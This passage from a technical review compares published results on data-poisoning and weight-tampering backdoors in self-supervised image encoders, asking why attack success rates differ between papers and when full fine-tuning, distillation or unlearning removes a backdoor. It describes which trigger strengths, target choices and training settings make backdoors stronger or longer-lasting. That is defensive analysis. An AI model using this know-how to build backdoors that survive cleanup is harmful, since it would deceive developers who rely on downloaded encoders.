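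Trigger strength can also change the success rate a lot, even with the encoder and head held fixed. In one experiment, Li and colleagues poisoned the data with a pattern of strength 50, then varied the strength only at test time. Increasing it from 50 to 250 raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR from 36 to 99 percent. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 67 percent for a trigger of strength 50 with the same dataset and pretraining method, so some variation between experiments is also unexplained.

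The strength of CTRL's pattern may explain why the attack did not fail in every study that used blur. Zhang and colleagues kept the standard MoCo v2 alterations, which include blur, but set the pattern's strength to 200. On ImageNet-100, they measured 28.8 percent, while Chen and colleagues found 1.1 percent.

Sun and colleagues have another explanation for CTRL's uneven record. Their own CIFAR-10 encoders reached about 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 80 percent in the CTRL paper, and CTRL did much worse on them. They attribute the difference to how the two teams implemented pretraining, and argue that a real developer would choose the more accurate version. But their results on other datasets don't suggest that accuracy itself protects an encoder. On ImageNet-100 with SimCLR, their encoder reached 71 percent accuracy, compared with 42 percent in the CTRL paper, yet CTRL's success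 rate was higher, at 47 percent instead of 20. The change in image size may have contributed.

### A trigger that hardly needs the backdoor

BLTO's results raise a different problem. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of about 99 percent for it with all four pretraining methods, higher than for any other attack. Because its triggers score highly even without backdoor training, they corrected these results with the clean-encoder baseline. The published corrections match a simple subtraction, which makes it possible to recover the baselines:

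| BLTO on CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, poisoned encoder | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Implied ASR, clean encoder | 86.0% | 90.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| Difference | 13.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.7 points | 15.6 points |

The likely reason is that the generator learns to draw features of the target class. When the target was nautilus, a shellfish with many tentacles, Sun and colleagues saw tentacle-like patterns in the trigger. An encoder that has learned what a nautilus looks like may respond to those patterns even if nobody poisoned it. If so, removing the poisoned images from the pretraining data would not protect the user.

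The corrected figures of 9 to 18 points shouldn't be read as the strength of a weak backdoor, either. When a clean encoder already sends 86 percent of images to the target class, poisoning can add at most 14 points. One can instead ask what share of the remaining images the poisoning captures:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}{1 - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

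For MoCo v2 this is 13.1/14.0, or about 94 percent, and the other three methods give 92 to 95 percent. These figures assume that images already assigned to the target class stay there after poisoning. The CIFAR-10 test leaves too little room to measure the backdoor, so a weaker trigger with a lower baseline would be more informative.

On ImageNet-100, the implied baselines are lower, between 8.5 and 30.5 percent, and poisoning adds 23 to 47 points. The backdoor is substantial, but its success rate is well below the 96 to 100 percent in the original paper. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the alterations used in pretraining, which they think damage invisible triggers. Sun and colleagues' own test suggests otherwise, since BLTO's success rate on ImageNet-100 was still 99 percent when they added blur. The two teams also used different amounts of poison, different encoders (ResNet-34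 in the original, ResNet-18 in the comparison) and different types of head, any of which could explain part of the gap.

Sun and colleagues include encoders without a backdoor in their main results and report success rates at chance level for them, about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on ImageNet-100. They don't specify which trigger they used to test these encoders. If it was BLTO's, the two papers contradict each other.

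A supplementary table in their paper lists 90.88 percent for a MoCo encoder without a backdoor, which would fit what Chen and colleagues found. But that figure and two others in the table also appear in a nearby table about batch size, so they may be copying errors.

The patch attack doesn't have this problem because a grid of random colours doesn't resemble any particular class. Saha and colleagues' clean encoders assigned almost no patched images to the target class.

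### Why does the patch attack score 9 percent in one paper and 51 in another?

The patch attack is the best case for comparing papers because so many teams have repeated it. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about attackers who don't know any labels, but it repeats the patch attack as an upper bound for its own methods. In that test, the attacker knows the labels and patches images from a single class. The team set aside a tenth of the training data for the head and poisoned 0.6 percent of the rest.

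| Test on ImageNet-100 | Pretraining | Poisoned share | Head | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | MoCo v2 | 0.5% | Linear, 1% of labels | 9% (mean of ten) |
| Li and colleagues | SimCLR | 1% | Two layers | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MoCo v2 | 0.5% | Linear, 10% of labels | 5.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | SimCLR | 1% | Nearest neighbours, all labels | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues | SimCLR | 0.6% | Linear, held-out 10% | 54% and 75% (two classes) |
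| Chen and colleagues | MoCo v2 | 0.5% | Linear | 51% |

Zhang and colleagues say that the false positives Saha and colleagues counted amount to a success rate below 10 percent. This is true of the MoCo v2 average but not of BYOL or MSF, so the original results were somewhat stronger than later papers suggested.

Several possible explanations don't account for the gap between 9 and 51 percent. Counting the 50 target-class images in the success rate could add at most about one point. Saha and colleagues got only 12 percent with MoCo v2 when they trained the head on 10 percent of the labels, so more labels don't explain the gap either. Chen and colleagues used patches from the same set, at the same size, on about the same number of photographs. Even the doubled dose in the original ablation reached only 34 percent.

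The choice of target class could account for much more. Wang and colleagues tested two ways to choose which images to patch without using labels. One groups similar images by clustering and patches one group, while the other searches directly for a tight set of images that differ from the rest. On ImageNet-100, 94 percent of the images picked by the clustering method belonged to one class, compared with 99.7 percent for the direct method. With MoCo v2 and the same kind of patch, the success rates were 12 and 50 percent, respectively. The difference in purity is small, so most of the gap probably comes from which images the attacker patched. With SimCLR, the success rates for the two classes that dominated these sets still differed by more than 20 percentage points when the attacker knew the labels and patched only images from the target class.

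The target class could explain the whole discrepancy for BYOL, since the 70 percent in the later comparison lies within the original range of 6 to 74 percent. The MoCo v2 discrepancy is harder to explain by target class, because none of the ten original runs exceeded 30 percent. Either Chen and colleagues' target was unusually easy to attack or something in the pretraining differed.

Pretraining length is one possible explanation for the higher numbers. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both pretrained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-100, while Saha and colleagues stopped at 200. Wang and colleagues' direct method, which in practice poisons almost a single class, reached 50 percent with MoCo v2 and 72 percent with BYOL. Chen and colleagues' patch attack reached 51 and 70 percent. Since two separate teams got similar results, the higher numbers are unlikely to be a fluke.

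Longer training doesn't generally help the attacker. When Chen and colleagues tracked the CorruptEncoder attack during pretraining, its success rate rose to between 60 and 80 percent within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. They saw a similar trend for CTRL. Like Sun and colleagues, they suspect the decline comes from the part of the loss that pushes different images apart. When success declines this way, reporting the best checkpoint overstates the risk from the encoder that a developer eventually publishes.

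Another candidate is feature normalization, or rescaling every feature to length 1 before it reaches the head. Chen and colleagues did this to stabilize training, and Saha and colleagues don't list it among their settings. A linear head adds a constant, the bias, to each class's score, so changing a feature's length can change the answer even if its direction stays the same. For example, if a triggered cat's feature gives "Rottweiler" an advantage of 0.1 per unit of length, but the bias for "cat" is 0.3 higher, "cat" wins by 0.2 at length 1 and "Rottweiler" wins by 0.2 at length 5. Normalization also changes what the head learns, because images with long features no longer dominate its training. It could raise or lower the success rate, and neither team measured its effect separately.

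Less visible pretraining settings can matter just as much. Sun and colleagues varied SimCLR's temperature, the constant τ in its loss, while attacking CIFAR-10 with BLTO. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90 percent, but the attack's success rate rose from 10 percent at τ = 0.1 to 12 percent at 0.2, 27 percent at 0.5 and 82 percent at 0.8. The result at 0.2 is hard to reconcile with the strong attack they report elsewhere at the same temperature. A developer who tunes only for accuracy could therefore strengthen or nearly eliminate a backdoor without noticing.

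Nobody has changed the class, training length and normalization one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. The two later studies are good evidence that a few hundred patched photographs can make a classifier assign half or more of all triggered images to the target class when the encoder stays frozen. They tested far fewer target classes than Saha and colleagues did, so the original ten runs are a better guide to how much the result varies between targets.

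## What happens when every weight is retrained?

The success rates so far all come from encoders with weights frozen after pretraining. Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, which can weaken the link between the trigger and the target class.

At least three studies have tested the same kind of backdoored encoder both frozen and fully tuned. Two of them, by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, studied data poisoning. The third, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022), tested BadEncoder, an attack that tampers with the encoder's weights. Saha and colleagues fully tuned a poisoned masked autoencoder but have no frozen result for comparison.

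| Attack | Attacker controls training? | Pretraining and downstream data | Labeled images per class | Full tuning | ASR, frozen | ASR, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, strength 50 | No | CIFAR-10 for both | 50 | – | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| CTRL, strength 100 | No | CIFAR-10 for both | 50 | – | 86.3% | 71.7% |
| Patch, images chosen by clustering | No | CIFAR-10 for both | 500 | 30 epochs | 98.8% | 83.2% |
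| Patch, images chosen by direct search | No | CIFAR-10 for both | 500 | 30 epochs | 88.2% | 70.4% |
| Patch, images chosen by label | No | CIFAR-10 for both | 500 | 30 epochs | 95.3% or 99.6% | 67.6% |
| Patch, images chosen by clustering | No | ImageNet-100 for both | about 130 | 15 epochs | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| Patch, images chosen by direct search | No | ImageNet-100 for both | about 130 | 15 epochs | 74.5% | 24.6% |
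| Patch, images chosen by label | No | ImageNet-100 for both | about 130 | 15 epochs | 53.5% or 75.0% | 19.5% |
| Patch, masked autoencoder | No | ImageNet-100 for both | about 13 | 100 epochs, base learning rate 0.0005 | – | 1.7% |
| BadEncoder | Yes | CIFAR-10, then STL-10 | 500 | 1 epoch, learning rate 0.0003 | 99.8% | 12.7% |

Apart from the masked autoencoder, every row uses a ResNet-18 pretrained with SimCLR, so neither the architecture nor the pretraining method explains the spread. The six patch rows above the masked autoencoder come from Wang and colleagues. For the version that chooses images by label, they froze two encoders per dataset, one for each target class. They give only one fully tuned result per dataset and don't say which target class it is for. They list no learning rate with these results.

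Chance is about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have ten classes each, and about 1 percent on ImageNet-100. A fair measure of survival therefore subtracts chance from both success rates:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{tuned}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{chance}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{frozen}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{chance}}}.$$

By this measure, CTRL keeps 96 percent of its effect at strength 50 and 81 percent at strength 100. The patch attacks keep 64 to 82 percent on CIFAR-10 but only 8 to 35 percent on ImageNet-100. BadEncoder keeps 3 percent. The measure uses chance as a rough substitute for a clean encoder that has also been fully tuned, because these three comparisons don't include one.

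Users can't tell from clean accuracy whether a backdoor has survived full tuning. Full tuning raised clean accuracy by one to four percentage points in all the CTRL and patch comparisons, whether the backdoor mostly survived or mostly disappeared. On CIFAR-10, one fully tuned classifier classified 88 percent of clean images correctly but still assigned 83 percent of triggered images to the target class.

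### How firm is the CTRL result?

Li and colleagues conclude that the choice between tuning only the head and tuning every weight has a "modest impact" on their attack, citing the 2.2-point gap at strength 50. That description fits less well at strength 100, their default at test time, where the gap is 14.6 points.

It is also unclear whether the two strengths refer to the poisoned photographs, the test images or both. Changing only the test-time strength would not change a classifier's clean accuracy, because clean images carry no trigger. But clean accuracy did differ between the two strengths, at 80.6 and 81.1 percent for the frozen classifiers and 84.4 and 84.5 percent for the fully tuned ones. The results for the two strengths therefore probably come from separate training runs, and perhaps from separately poisoned encoders. If the encoders did differ, the larger loss at strength 100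 may reflect that difference and have little to do with the strength of the trigger.

The 2.2-point gap is too small to distinguish from no change. Li and colleagues give no error margins for this comparison, and their success rate for a strength-50 trigger varies by 31 points between experiments on the same dataset with the same pretraining method.

The missing settings for full tuning matter more. Li and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.2, a batch size of 512 and 20 epochs for the head, but nothing for full tuning. By default, they train on 50 labeled images from each of ten classes, and all 500 fit into a single batch. If full tuning followed the same schedule, each epoch consisted of one update, and the encoder's weights changed only 20 times. Clean accuracy rose by almost four points, so the tuning did something useful, but a user who trains for longer might see a different result.

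A smaller flaw is that the team took the 500 labeled images from the test set, then measured accuracy and ASR on the whole set. Those images make up 5 percent of it, so the overlap can't account for a 65 percent success rate.

CTRL shows that full fine-tuning does not always remove a poisoned backdoor. The lower of its two results after full fine-tuning is more than six times the 9.9 percent that Li and colleagues measured for the trigger on a clean SimCLR encoder.

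### The same attack on two datasets

Wang and colleagues ran their test partly because Sha and colleagues had reported that well-chosen fine-tuning removes almost all existing backdoors. The linear head and the fully tuned classifier both learned from the same held-out tenth of the training data, so the number of labels doesn't confound the comparison.

One paper concludes that its backdoors resist fine-tuning "to some extent", and cites attack success rates of 83 percent on CIFAR-10 and 25 percent on ImageNet-100. These are the highest rates on each dataset, and they come from different versions of the attack. The clustering version reached 83 percent on CIFAR-10 but only 4 percent on ImageNet-100.

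Accuracy on triggered images followed a similar pattern. For the clustering version on ImageNet-100, it rose from 35 to 58 percent after full tuning, only six points below the accuracy on clean images. The patch lowers accuracy by a few points even without a working backdoor. When the team patched randomly chosen photographs instead of a single group, the ASR was only about 1 percent, but the frozen classifier still lost more than three points on patched test images. On CIFAR-10, in contrast, the fully tuned classifier got only 25 percent of triggered images right, compared with 88 percent of clean ones.

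The amount of tuning probably doesn't explain the difference between the datasets. It came to 150,000 image presentations on CIFAR-10 (30 epochs over 5,000 images) and about 195,000 on ImageNet-100 (15 epochs over about 13,000 images). The dose of poison also differs less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues poisoned 6 percent of the CIFAR-10 pretraining data and 0.6 percent of the ImageNet-100 data, but both amounts equal about 60 percent of one class.

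The attack's success rate on the frozen encoder doesn't explain the difference between datasets either. The direct-search version started from fairly similar rates, 88 percent on CIFAR-10 and 74 percent on ImageNet-100, but retraining every weight lowered the first by 18 points and the second by 50. The datasets also differ in image size, number of classes and number of labels per class, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

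The attack that did better with a frozen encoder did not always do better after full tuning on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, the version that chose images by label, helped by perfect labels, had a success rate of at least 95 percent with a frozen encoder, compared with 88 percent for the direct-search version. After full tuning, its rate was 67.6 percent, slightly below that of the direct-search version. Linear probing could therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order for a user who plans to tune every weight.

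### The masked autoencoder has two possible explanations

Saha and colleagues pretrained a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, as a masked autoencoder for 800 epochs on the same kind of poisoned data as their other encoders, then tuned the whole network on 1 percent of the ImageNet-100 labels. The trigger produced an average of 82 false positives out of 4,950 images, compared with 13 for a clean encoder. This low count looks at first like strong evidence that full tuning removes poisoned backdoors.

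The backdoor still had some effect. Across the ten target classes, false positives ranged from 13 for "vacuum cleaner" to 291 for "gas mask", which is 5.9 percent of the images outside that class. A clean encoder produced 52 for "gas mask". But the average effect was small, and accuracy on patched images was about 55 percent for both the clean and the poisoned encoders.

The difficulty is that Saha and colleagues changed the pretraining method and the tuning method together. They did so for a practical reason, since the masked autoencoder performed poorly with a linear head on so few labels. As a result, two of the four combinations needed to tell the causes apart are missing:

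| Mean false positives, poisoned encoder | Frozen encoder, linear head | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining matches two views (MoCo v2, MSF, BYOL) | 461, 830 and 1,442 | not tested |
| Pretraining reconstructs hidden pixels (masked autoencoder) | not tested | 82 |

The 82 false positives after full tuning have two possible explanations. If the frozen masked autoencoder would also have produced about 80, the poison never took hold during pretraining and full tuning had nothing to remove. If it would have produced 1,000, full tuning removed more than nine-tenths of a working backdoor. Saha and colleagues mention both explanations and leave the question to future work.

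The first explanation is plausible because most accounts of how these attacks work rely on the model matching two views, which masked autoencoders don't do. The second is also plausible because Wang and colleagues' attacks weakened so much on the same dataset.

Wang and colleagues' results partly fill the empty cell in the top row. After full tuning on ImageNet-100, two of their three SimCLR backdoors still scored 20 to 25 percent, far above the masked autoencoder's 1.7 percent. This suggests that full tuning alone may not explain Saha and colleagues' low figure. But the third backdoor scored only 4 percent, and Wang and colleagues used ten times as many labels and a different architecture, so the comparison is inconclusive.

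The rows of the table also differ in architecture, since the view-matching encoders were all ResNet-18s. Transformers can be vulnerable too, at least to BLTO. Sun and colleagues attacked a smaller vision transformer on ImageNet-100 with that trigger and measured an 83 percent success rate, compared with 96 percent for a ResNet-34. Part of that 83 percent probably comes from the trigger's resemblance to the target class.

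The tuning recipe may also have weakened patch triggers in particular. It included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion, and random erasing, which blanks out rectangles. Both train a classifier not to rely on one small region. Saha and colleagues did not test the recipe without these two augmentations.

The easiest way to distinguish between the explanations would be to fine-tune all the weights of the poisoned MoCo v2 and BYOL encoders on the same 1 percent of labels, which would fill the top right cell without any new pretraining. Testing the frozen masked autoencoder with more labels would fill the other empty cell.

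### BadEncoder after one epoch

Sha and colleagues measured the sharpest drop in ASR. They used the official code for Jia and colleagues' attack to backdoor a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, then built classifiers for STL-10, another ten-class set of everyday objects and animals. The ASR was 99.8 percent with the encoder frozen, but fell to 12.7 percent within one epoch when they trained every weight. This is close to chance for ten classes, and Jia and colleagues measured a similar 10.4 percent in one of their tests on an encoder without a backdoor.

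One epoch here is very little training. Sha and colleagues say the STL-10 training set has 50,000 labeled images, but the standard release has 5,000. At the batch size of 256 they used for pretraining, one epoch on 5,000 images would take about 20 updates.

Sha and colleagues say that full tuning "always" removes the backdoor immediately in this setting, based on one attack and a few pairs of small datasets. At least one of those pairs had no working backdoor to remove. When they pretrained on STL-10 and used CIFAR-10 downstream, the attack success rate was only 0.2 percent even with the encoder frozen.

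A rate that far below chance suggests that BadEncoder did gather the triggered images around its reference photograph, but the new head put that region in the wrong class. Almost every triggered image would then get the same wrong label, and the ASR would be near zero. The backdoor would still damage the classifier, but it wouldn't produce the class the attacker intended. If the attack had instead failed to move the triggered images, some of them would still have landed in the target class.

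The same study also has evidence that a backdoor can survive training every weight on clean data. Sha and colleagues tested ordinary supervised classifiers, which have no separate pretraining stage, with a trigger that blends a faint picture into the whole image. After 100 epochs of conventional full tuning on clean CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 97.8 percent. In another experiment, they took supervised classifiers pretrained on CIFAR-100 with a patch backdoor, gave them a new final layer and tuned them on CIFAR-10. The ASR was 37.8 percent after one epoch and stayed at around 20 percent after 20 epochs. This second experiment is closer to what happens with a downloaded encoder, because the user replaces the old link between features and labels with a newly trained one.

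BadEncoder collapses quickly under full tuning, but not every attack on an encoder's weights does. Jia and colleagues designed BadEncoder to make the released encoder respond to the trigger, but none of its three goals addresses later changes to the weights. Full tuning should also hurt Latent Backdoor, which depends on frozen layers, but the attack in *Poison-then-Hide* needs full tuning to work.

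*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* presents another weight-tampering attack. Its ASR stayed between 91 and 100 percent on three datasets when the defender added noise to the images during downstream training and at test time. But that experiment tests whether noise disrupts the trigger, not whether retraining the encoder removes the backdoor.

### Distillation and unlearning

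Two other procedures produce an encoder with new weights, and researchers have tested them on more of the poisoning attacks. In distillation, the defender trains a fresh student network to imitate the backdoored encoder on clean, unlabeled images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the student has little chance to learn the encoder's response to it.

Distillation on clean images worked well against the original patch attack. Saha and colleagues distilled MoCo v2 encoders that had received twice the usual amount of poison. With a clean quarter of ImageNet-100, false positives fell from 1,683 to 38, close to the level of an unpoisoned encoder, and accuracy on clean images fell from 50 to 45 percent. With only 5 percent of the dataset, false positives were still low, at 54, but accuracy dropped to 32 percent. Chen and colleagues found that distillation also brought the ASR of Noisy Alignment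 below 1 percent but lowered accuracy considerably. Distillation and full fine-tuning both train every weight on clean images, but they are not interchangeable, because full fine-tuning has usually raised accuracy.

BLTO seems to be the exception. Sun and colleagues distilled a backdoored encoder using the entire clean CIFAR-10 training set, and the ASR fell only from 90 to 81 percent. They take this as a sign that their backdoor is robust, but Chen and colleagues' results imply that BLTO's trigger already achieves an ASR between 81 and 90 percent on clean CIFAR-10 encoders. Distillation may therefore have removed everything the poison added and left only the trigger's natural resemblance to the target class, which even extensive clean training is unlikely to remove.

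Sun and colleagues also tried I-BAU, a defence that searches for image changes that fool the classifier and trains it to resist them. After 50 epochs, the ASR had fallen to 57 percent, and clean accuracy had dropped from 91 to 80 percent. This ASR is well below what the trigger reaches on clean encoders, probably because I-BAU makes the classifier less sensitive to adversarial patterns in general. A test of BLTO under plain full fine-tuning would need a clean encoder tuned in the same way for comparison.

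### Why the results are compatible

CTRL shows that a backdoor planted by poisoning can survive full tuning, and BadEncoder shows that full tuning can remove a backdoor almost at once. Both findings can hold because the effect of full tuning varies. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same attack on the same architecture kept about four-fifths of its effect on one dataset and less than a tenth on another.

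The comparison between CTRL and BadEncoder can't show whether poisoned backdoors outlast tampered ones by shaping the features throughout pretraining, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for both stages, so their encoder had already adapted to the kind of images used for fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues switched to STL-10, whose images are larger and come from a different source. CTRL's trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image, while BadEncoder's is a patch. Sha and colleagues also had ten times as many labels, if they used the standard training set.

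The biggest difference may have been the tuning itself. Sha and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, while Li and colleagues' settings for full tuning are unknown. If both teams kept the batch sizes they list for other stages, and Li and colleagues kept the 20 epochs they used for the head, both might have made about 20 updates. In that case, the size of each step could still explain the opposite outcomes, but the length of training would not.

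None of these studies ran a direct test, which would fine-tune a poisoned encoder and a BadEncoder-style one on the same labeled images with the same settings. The two encoders would need similar attack success rates when frozen.

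## What decides whether full fine-tuning removes a backdoor?

Full fine-tuning left most of a patch backdoor in place on CIFAR-10 and removed most of it on ImageNet-100. Since the user's labeled images contain no trigger, any weakening is a side effect of learning to classify ordinary images. How much the backdoor weakens depends on how much the network's features for the trigger overlap with its features for ordinary images, and on how far training moves the weights.

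### A linear example

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an image consists of three numbers: how much it looks like a Rottweiler, how much it looks like a cat, and how much of the trigger it contains. One layer turns these into a Rottweiler score and a cat score by multiplying them by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A clean cat, (0, 1, 0), gets a Rottweiler score of 0 and a cat score of 1. A cat with the trigger, (0, 1, 1), gets a Rottweiler score of 2 and a cat score of 1, so the classifier calls it a Rottweiler.

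A training step on an image x changes the layer's weights W by −ηδxᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ lists the errors in the layer's outputs. The layer's response to the trigger direction r = (0, 0, 1) is Wr, which changes by −ηδ(xᵀr). Clean images have no component along r, so xᵀr is zero and Wr stays at (2, 0) however long the user trains on them. Adding layers on top wouldn't alter this, because they affect only δ.

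Wr changes only through weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With decay strength λ, the trigger response after T steps is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its original size.

| Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | Loss after 20 steps | Loss after 10,000 steps | Steps needed to halve the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.002% | 1% | about 693,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.1% | 39% | about 13,900 |

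A loss of 39 percent leaves a trigger response of 1.2, which is still above the cat score of 1. Weight decay is also far too slow to explain why BadEncoder collapsed within one epoch.

The backdoor can still fail in this example while Wr stays exactly the same. Suppose clean training makes the classifier more confident about ordinary images and changes the weights to

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -0.6 & 2 \\ -0.6 & 1.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

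The trigger column hasn't changed, but the triggered cat now gets a Rottweiler score of 1.4 and a cat score of 1.6. Clean training has strengthened the evidence for "cat" until it outweighs the trigger. So a drop in ASR doesn't prove that training has removed the network's response to the trigger.

### Why deep networks behave differently

In a real network, clean images usually share some features with the trigger. A patch of coloured blotches and a photograph of a cat both contain edges and colours, for example. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so adjusting a filter to work better on cats also changes its response to the patch. That change can strengthen or weaken the backdoor, because the labeled images contain no information about which way it should go.

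Full fine-tuning also changes the later layers, so they could start to process the first layer's response to the trigger differently even if that response stayed fixed. Normalization layers rescale a layer's outputs according to how widely those outputs vary, so the trigger's influence also depends on the size of its response relative to the responses to ordinary images. Training on clean images can change that ratio without changing the trigger response.

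*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) averaged the difference in internal activations between clean and triggered copies of the same images to find a single trigger direction. Editing the activations or weights using this direction lowered the ASR. Finding the direction this way requires the trigger, so it isn't a practical defence. But the result suggests that a backdoor can depend largely on one direction inside a network, even when the trigger looks complicated in pixels. If so, whether clean training disturbs the backdoor depends partly on how much the network uses that direction for ordinary images.

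### Is removal only a matter of enough training?

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved that enough clean training removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. Such a loss curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount, so it has exactly one lowest point.

In their setting, a fraction α of the attacker's training mixture is poisoned. Training on that mixture ends at weights θ_mix, while training on clean data alone would have ended at θ₀. The distance between them satisfies

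$$\lVert\theta_{\text{mix}}-\theta_0\rVert \le \frac{\alpha\,\lVert\nabla L_p(\theta_0)\rVert}{\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b}.$$

Here L_p is the loss on the poisoned examples, and σ_p and σ_b are the smallest curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses. When the user fine-tunes on clean data, the weights descend into the clean bowl. Its only lowest point is θ₀, so they end up there wherever they started. With a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t, the theorem puts them within a distance ε of θ₀ after

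$$\frac{\alpha\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

steps, where γ_p is the largest curvature of the poisoned loss. If the two smallest curvatures are equal, doubling the poisoned share doubles the number of steps.

The theorem doesn't cover the linear example, because the clean loss there is flat along the trigger direction. Changing Wr doesn't affect the loss on any clean image. Weight decay would add curvature λ in that direction and make removal possible in principle. But if λ is 0.0001, the theorem's learning rate would start at 10,000 and not fall to 0.01 until the millionth step, and nobody trains with such a schedule.

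Deep networks depart further from the assumption because their losses have many minima, and training can settle in different ones. Pretraining depends on this, because if fine-tuning reached the same weights from any starting point, a pretrained encoder would give no better final classifier than random weights would. The user wants fine-tuning to preserve what the encoder has learned, which may include a backdoor.

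The proof also assumes that the clean data come from the same distribution as the original training data. It covers supervised learning in which the attacker falsifies labels and the clean training continues the original task. A user who downloads a self-supervised encoder changes the loss, adds a new head and often changes the dataset.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also tested deep networks, and the results only partly matched the theorem. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), then updated them 15 times with new data. Before each update they rotated the digits a little further or shifted the colours of the photographs, to imitate gradual real-world change. They used three supervised attacks: BadNets, which stamps a small patch on images; Blend, which mixes in a faint picture; and WaNet, which slightly warps the image. Updates with clean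 data gradually weakened all three.

The experiments compared conditions by counting how many updates a backdoor survived with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50 percent. Increasing the poisoned share of the data at first prolonged survival, as the theorem predicts, but beyond a certain share, more poison shortened it, eventually to zero. More noticeable triggers lasted longer. Larger changes in the data made backdoors fade sooner, an effect the theorem doesn't address.

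They also found that backdoors usually lasted longer when the attacker poisoned the original training data rather than a later update. They suggest that full training embeds the backdoor more broadly in the network. This makes it more plausible that poisoned pretraining leaves durable backdoors. However, their networks learned the trigger from false labels, which self-supervised pretraining doesn't use.

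### The direction and size of each step

A more general way to think about removal is to ask what one clean training step does to the backdoor loss, meaning the classifier's loss when triggered images count as members of the target class. A low backdoor loss means the backdoor works. Let g be the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean images, g_bd the gradient of the backdoor loss and H the matrix of its curvatures. For a small step,

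$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta g) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{bd}}^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g.$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the middle term is zero and the clean step has little effect on the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposing directions and can strengthen it if they point in similar directions.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues developed the first case in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They proved that clean training leaves the network's output on triggered images unchanged if the total change in the weights is at right angles to the gradient of that output. The proof treats the network as approximately linear in its weights. Under that approximation, a change at right angles to the gradient cannot alter the output, so the assumption is almost the same as the conclusion.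 The theorem's practical relevance depends on how often real training comes close to meeting that assumption.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After ten epochs of training on data poisoned with BadNets, the attack success rate was 100 percent. It was still 100 percent after another 100 epochs on clean data alone, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 91 percent. The backdoor and clean gradients ended up about 73 degrees apart. They count about 70 degrees as orthogonal for deep networks, but the cosine of 73 degrees is roughly 0.3, well above the zero overlap in the theorem. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the backdoor persists than that the proposed explanation is correct.

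An attacker with enough control might try to make the gradients point the same way. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes an attack on models that match images with captions, and derives a bound on how much of the backdoor a clean training step can erase. If the gradients align and the learning rate is small enough, the bound implies that clean fine-tuning does not reduce the ASR. The learning rate must be small because the last term in the approximation grows with η².

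That term also helps explain why small steps often fail to remove a backdoor. Once the classifier responds reliably to the trigger, the backdoor loss is near a low point and g_bd is close to zero. The middle term then has little effect in either direction. The curvature term is usually positive there, so it raises the backdoor loss, but a small η makes it tiny. Multiplying the learning rate by ten multiplies it by 100. (The approximation itself becomes unreliable when the steps are very large.)

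*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports results that fit this account. Its experiments fine-tuned backdoored models on all the available clean samples, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure to remove the backdoor. For most of the four attacks, the backdoor loss stayed low throughout fine-tuning. The paper describes these models as trapped in a "backdoor region" and proposes moving the weights further from their starting point. BadNets was the exception here, but it survived 100 clean epochs in the experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, so the type of attack alone doesn't determine the outcome.

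### When do an encoder's features move far?

Kumar and colleagues studied why full fine-tuning of a pretrained encoder often improves accuracy on images like the training data but reduces it on images from elsewhere. They did not study backdoors. For a linear encoder B, they proved that training leaves Bu unchanged for any direction u at right angles to all the training images, which generalizes the result in the linear example. Features change only in the directions the training images use, and they call this uneven change feature distortion.

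The head is a large part of the cause. A new head usually starts with random weights, so it classifies poorly at first. Full fine-tuning trains the head and the encoder together, and while the head is still poor, its errors cause large and partly wrong changes to the encoder. If the user trains the head alone first, it already fits the features when full fine-tuning begins, and the encoder changes much less.

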